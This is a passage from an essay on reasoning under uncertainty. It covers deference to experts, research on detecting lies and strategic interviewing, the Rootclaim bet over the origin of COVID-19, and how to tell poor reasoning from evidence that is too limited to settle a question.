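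They also argue that people stop looking too soon when their first few pieces of evidence agree. Wald's sequential test also allows early stopping, but only when the reports are independent and their reliability is known. Five videos that YouTube selected to hold someone's attention don't meet either condition.

*Do your own research!* (Levy, 2022) cites studies of online groups that reject official accounts and finds that many of them take evidence very seriously. Members of the largest conspiracy forum on Reddit spend a lot of time discussing which sources count as evidence. Some groups opposed to mask rules during the pandemic banned links to other people's interpretations of the data, told members to analyse the raw figures by county, and ran tutorials on how to do it. These cases show that diligence doesn't protect people from error, but they don't show that research caused the groups'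 beliefs, since people who already distrust experts have more reason to do their own research.

Levy argues that a non-expert who examines such evidence herself is more likely to end up with a false belief than one who defers to experts. He thinks expertise is so narrow that even a cognitive neuroscientist may be unable to assess claims in developmental neuroscience. He does recommend "shallow research", reading mainstream sources to decide which experts to trust. He also thinks people can study the details to understand a subject better, as long as they don't expect to overturn the expert view. He weakened his claim about deference slightly on a reviewer's advice, because many published findings in several sciences have failed to hold up when other researchers repeated the experiments.

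His case is strongest where experts agree and have been able to correct each other. He also says that a person's own research can't be expected to do better than even an unreliable authority. That seems too strong when the authority has an interest in the answer. If the only laboratory that tested the river belongs to the factory and always clears the factory, the reader learns nothing by deferring to it and could learn more from a single water sample of her own.

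### Telling when someone is lying

People are only slightly better than chance at judging whether a speaker is lying, so meeting the two chemists may not help the reader much in telling which of them is. In 2006, Charles Bond and Bella DePaulo combined the results of 206 research reports, covering more than 24,000 people who had made such judgments without special help. These people were right 54% of the time, when chance would give 50%. They correctly classified 61% of true statements but only 47% of lies.

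From these figures, a judgement that someone is lying has a likelihood ratio of 0.47/0.39, or 1.2, which is about 0.27 bits of evidence for a lie. A judgement that he is telling the truth gives about 0.2 bits of evidence for the truth. The average gain is only about 0.02 bits per judgement, so reaching odds of 99 to 1 would take roughly 350 independent judgements. But the judgements of 350 people who watch the same chemist wouldn't be independent. In later work, Bond and DePaulo found that speakers differ greatly in how honest they look, whether or not they are lying, so a lying chemist with an honest face will fool most of the 350.

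Most of these experiments used short recordings of people who had little to lose, and the judges knew nothing else about them. People do better when they have other evidence. When Hee Sun Park and colleagues asked students in 2002 how they had discovered a lie in their own lives, most said they had learned the truth afterwards from another person, physical evidence or a confession. Very few said they had detected the lie at the time from the liar's manner.

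General suspicion doesn't seem to help either. In experiments described in the Association for Psychological Science's *Truth and Lies, Courts and Spies*, Barbara Spellman and Lee Hendricks offered people a choice between a certain prize of gold pieces and an 80% chance of a larger one. People avoided the gamble more when told that the uncertainty came from a deceptive source than when told that it came from an ignorant one, though the chance was 80% in both cases. Spellman concluded that suspicion makes people more conservative but no more vigilant. A reader could mistake this caution for good judgement and so stay at 50% on a disputed question.

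Spellman, Elizabeth Tenney and others also studied how people judge sources who get something wrong. People normally believe a confident source more. But if two sources each make a mistake, people come to trust the one who had expressed doubt about the mistaken point more than the one who had been sure. That is a reasonable use of a checkable claim, since the source who expressed doubt has shown better calibration.

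Interviewers detect lies much better when they have some evidence and hold it back. Maria Hartwig and colleagues tested this in 2006 with 82 Swedish police trainees and 82 mock suspects, some of whom had stolen a wallet. Each trainee interviewed one suspect and knew some facts that pointed to him. Half of the trainees had learned to let the suspect tell his story first, then ask about the facts without revealing them. A guilty suspect who doesn't know what the interviewer knows may contradict a fingerprint by denying that he was near the wallet. An innocent suspect has less reason to hide that he was there.

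The trained interviewers judged 85% of suspects correctly, compared with 56% for the others. If both kinds of error were equally common, a trained interviewer's verdict would provide about 2.5 bits of evidence, and an untrained one's about 0.35. Each percentage comes from only 41 interviews, so the trained group's true accuracy could easily be closer to 75%. A 2014 review by Hartwig, Pär Anders Granhag and Timothy Luke supported the main idea. Liars contradicted the evidence more than honest people did under any method of interviewing, but the difference was much larger when interviewers held the evidence back (1.9 standard deviations, compared with 1.1). The review covered only a few experiments, many of them by the same researchers.

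The method works only if the interviewer has a fact that the suspect doesn't know she has. If the reader knows from a shift log that one of the chemists was at the factory on the night the valve opened, she should ask him about that night before she mentions the log. If everything she knows comes from books he has also read, he can prepare an account that fits all of it.

### A hundred thousand dollars on the origin of COVID-19

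Capable people on both sides of a bet about the origin of COVID-19 studied the question for a long time and reached opposite conclusions. Rootclaim, a project founded by the Israeli entrepreneur Saar Wilf, analyses public controversies with Bayes' rule. It had concluded that the virus probably escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan, China. *High Stakes Bet on CoViD's Origins*, a blog post from before the debate, gives Rootclaim's estimate as 89%. Rootclaim invited anyone who disagreed to a debate in front of judges, with each side depositing $100,000. According to Astral Codex Ten's *Practically-A-Book Review*, the challenge was accepted by Peter Miller, an Astral Codex Ten commenter with no public reputation in the field, who thought the virus had passed to people from animals.

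The two sides agreed on two judges, the microbiologist Will Van Treuren and the applied mathematician Eric Stansifer. Each could decide for a laboratory origin or a natural one, or remain undecided. The debate's three sessions produced about 17 hours of video. In the first two, each side spoke for about 90 minutes, followed by shorter exchanges and questions from the judges. The debaters shared their slides ten days before each session and answered written questions two days before it. Wilf argued against Miller in the first session, and the biotechnology entrepreneur Yuri Deigin took Rootclaim's side in the second, which dealt with the virus's genes.

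Miller relied heavily on the known early cases, many of which clustered around a market that sold live wild animals. Rootclaim stressed that Wuhan had a leading coronavirus laboratory, and that the virus had an unusual genetic feature that helps it infect human cells. In February 2024, both judges decided in favor of a natural origin, and Miller won the money.

Scott Alexander, who writes Astral Codex Ten, compared the estimates of six people who had followed the whole debate, including both debaters and both judges. Their odds ranged over 23 orders of magnitude, or about 76 bits. Excluding Miller's estimate reduced the range to about seven orders of magnitude, or 23 bits, and excluding Wilf's as well reduced it to a factor of 50, or 5.6 bits. A factor of 50 in odds can correspond to a small difference in probability. For example, odds of 10 to 1 and 500 to 1 are probabilities of 91% and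 99.8%.

Miller's figure probably shouldn't count. In Astral Codex Ten's *Highlights From The Comments On The Lab Leak Debate*, Alexander says that Miller never meant his most extreme odds seriously, and apologises for presenting them in a way that led many readers to hold them against him. But the remaining 23 bits are still a very large disagreement between people who had heard the same facts and knew how to use Bayes' rule. Some of it could come from different priors, but the rest must come from different likelihood ratios for the same facts. At least some of these people therefore badly misjudged the strength of the evidence.

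In *Rootclaim's COVID-19 Origins debate results* (2024), Wilf blames the judges' verdict partly on how they combined the two sides' numbers. He writes that Rootclaim gave cautious figures for its own evidence while Miller gave extreme ones, and that the judges took some average of the two whenever they couldn't decide who was right. Averaging like this would reward exaggeration. Suppose the two sides' best facts are equally strong, but Rootclaim says its fact is worth 10 to 1, Miller says his is worth 10,000 to 1, and each says the other's is worth nothing. A judge who goes halfway on a logarithmic scale gives Rootclaim's fact about 3 to 1 and Miller's 100 to 1, and ends up at about 32 to 1 for Miller. But this is the losing side's explanation, and it doesn't show that the two sides' facts were equally strong, or that a better way of combining the numbers would have reversed the verdict.

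The verdict is some evidence about the origin of the virus, but its strength depends on why the judges agreed. If each judge independently had an 80% chance of being right, two votes for a natural origin would favour it by 16 to 1. But they watched the same debate. Suppose there was an even chance that both would instead simply follow the better debater, who was equally likely to be on either side. Their agreement would then favour a natural origin by only about 2 to 1. Anyone who risks $100,000 on a debate probably expects to argue well, which makes it harder to tell how much of Miller's success came from his being right.

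Evidence published since the debate is mixed. In September 2024, a study of swabs from the market reported genetic material from raccoon dogs and other susceptible animals at stalls where the virus was also found, though this didn't prove that the animals had carried it. In January 2025, the American Central Intelligence Agency said, with low confidence, that a research-related origin was more likely. In June 2025, a World Health Organization advisory group reported that most of the available scientific evidence supported a natural origin, but that it couldn't rule out a laboratory accident. *Evidence and Echoes* (Kerrissey and Tofel, 2025), a teaching case on the controversy, describes how scientists quickly settled on a natural origin in 2020 and heavily criticised people who disagreed, although many later acknowledged that a laboratory origin was quite possible.

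While the answer is unknown, nobody can say whether the judges or Wilf came closer to it. Even with a definite answer, this debate would be only one result. To find out whether such debates lead judges to the truth, researchers would need to hold many of them on questions whose answers later became known.

### Poor reasoning and missing evidence

Poor reasoning and a limit on what the evidence can show can both leave people disagreeing after years of study, but their effects differ. Oskamp's readers clearly reasoned badly, since they expected 13 right answers and got seven. It is harder to tell why their accuracy stayed flat as they read more. They may have misread the file, or the file may not have contained the answers. In the second case, an ideal reader would have scored no better, but she would have noticed that she was learning nothing and kept her confidence low.

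For the false news articles, a ceiling is a less likely explanation. The fact-checkers often agreed that an article was false within a day or so of its publication, when no other fact-checker was likely to have covered it, so much of the evidence the searchers lacked was available to somebody with more skill or time. A ceiling seems more likely when people judge liars by their manner. Bond and DePaulo found that people with professional experience of liars, such as police officers, did no better than students. Hartwig's trainees improved by drawing a different kind of evidence out of the suspects, not by learning to read faces.

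The COVID-19 dispute seems to involve both problems. The spread of estimates after the debate shows that some people weighed the evidence badly, but not that the evidence was too weak to settle the question. A better sign of that weakness is the information that nobody outside China has been able to examine. The World Health Organization's group asked for genetic sequences from early patients, details of the animals on sale in Wuhan's markets, and information about work and safety at its laboratories, and said China had not supplied them. Another 17 hours of debate about the published evidence would not supply them either.

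A new kind of evidence can remove such a limit. In 1979, anthrax killed more than 60 people in the Soviet city of Sverdlovsk. The authorities blamed contaminated meat, American officials suspected a military laboratory, and outside experts argued about it for over a decade with little evidence. After the Soviet Union collapsed, researchers visited the city, interviewed the victims' families and mapped where the victims had been. Most had lived or worked in a narrow strip that was downwind of a military base on one particular day in April. Contaminated meat could hardly explain that pattern.

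The reader by the river could test herself on older disputes about dead fish whose causes later became known. For each case, she would read only the kind of books she has on her own river, write down a probability, and then look up the answer. If careful readers of such books usually got close to the truth and she didn't, the fault would be in her method. If nobody did better than chance, the books would be limiting her. Settled disputes may have been the easier ones, a bias she can't remove, so even a good score would somewhat overstate how much she can learn from the books about a dispute that is still open.
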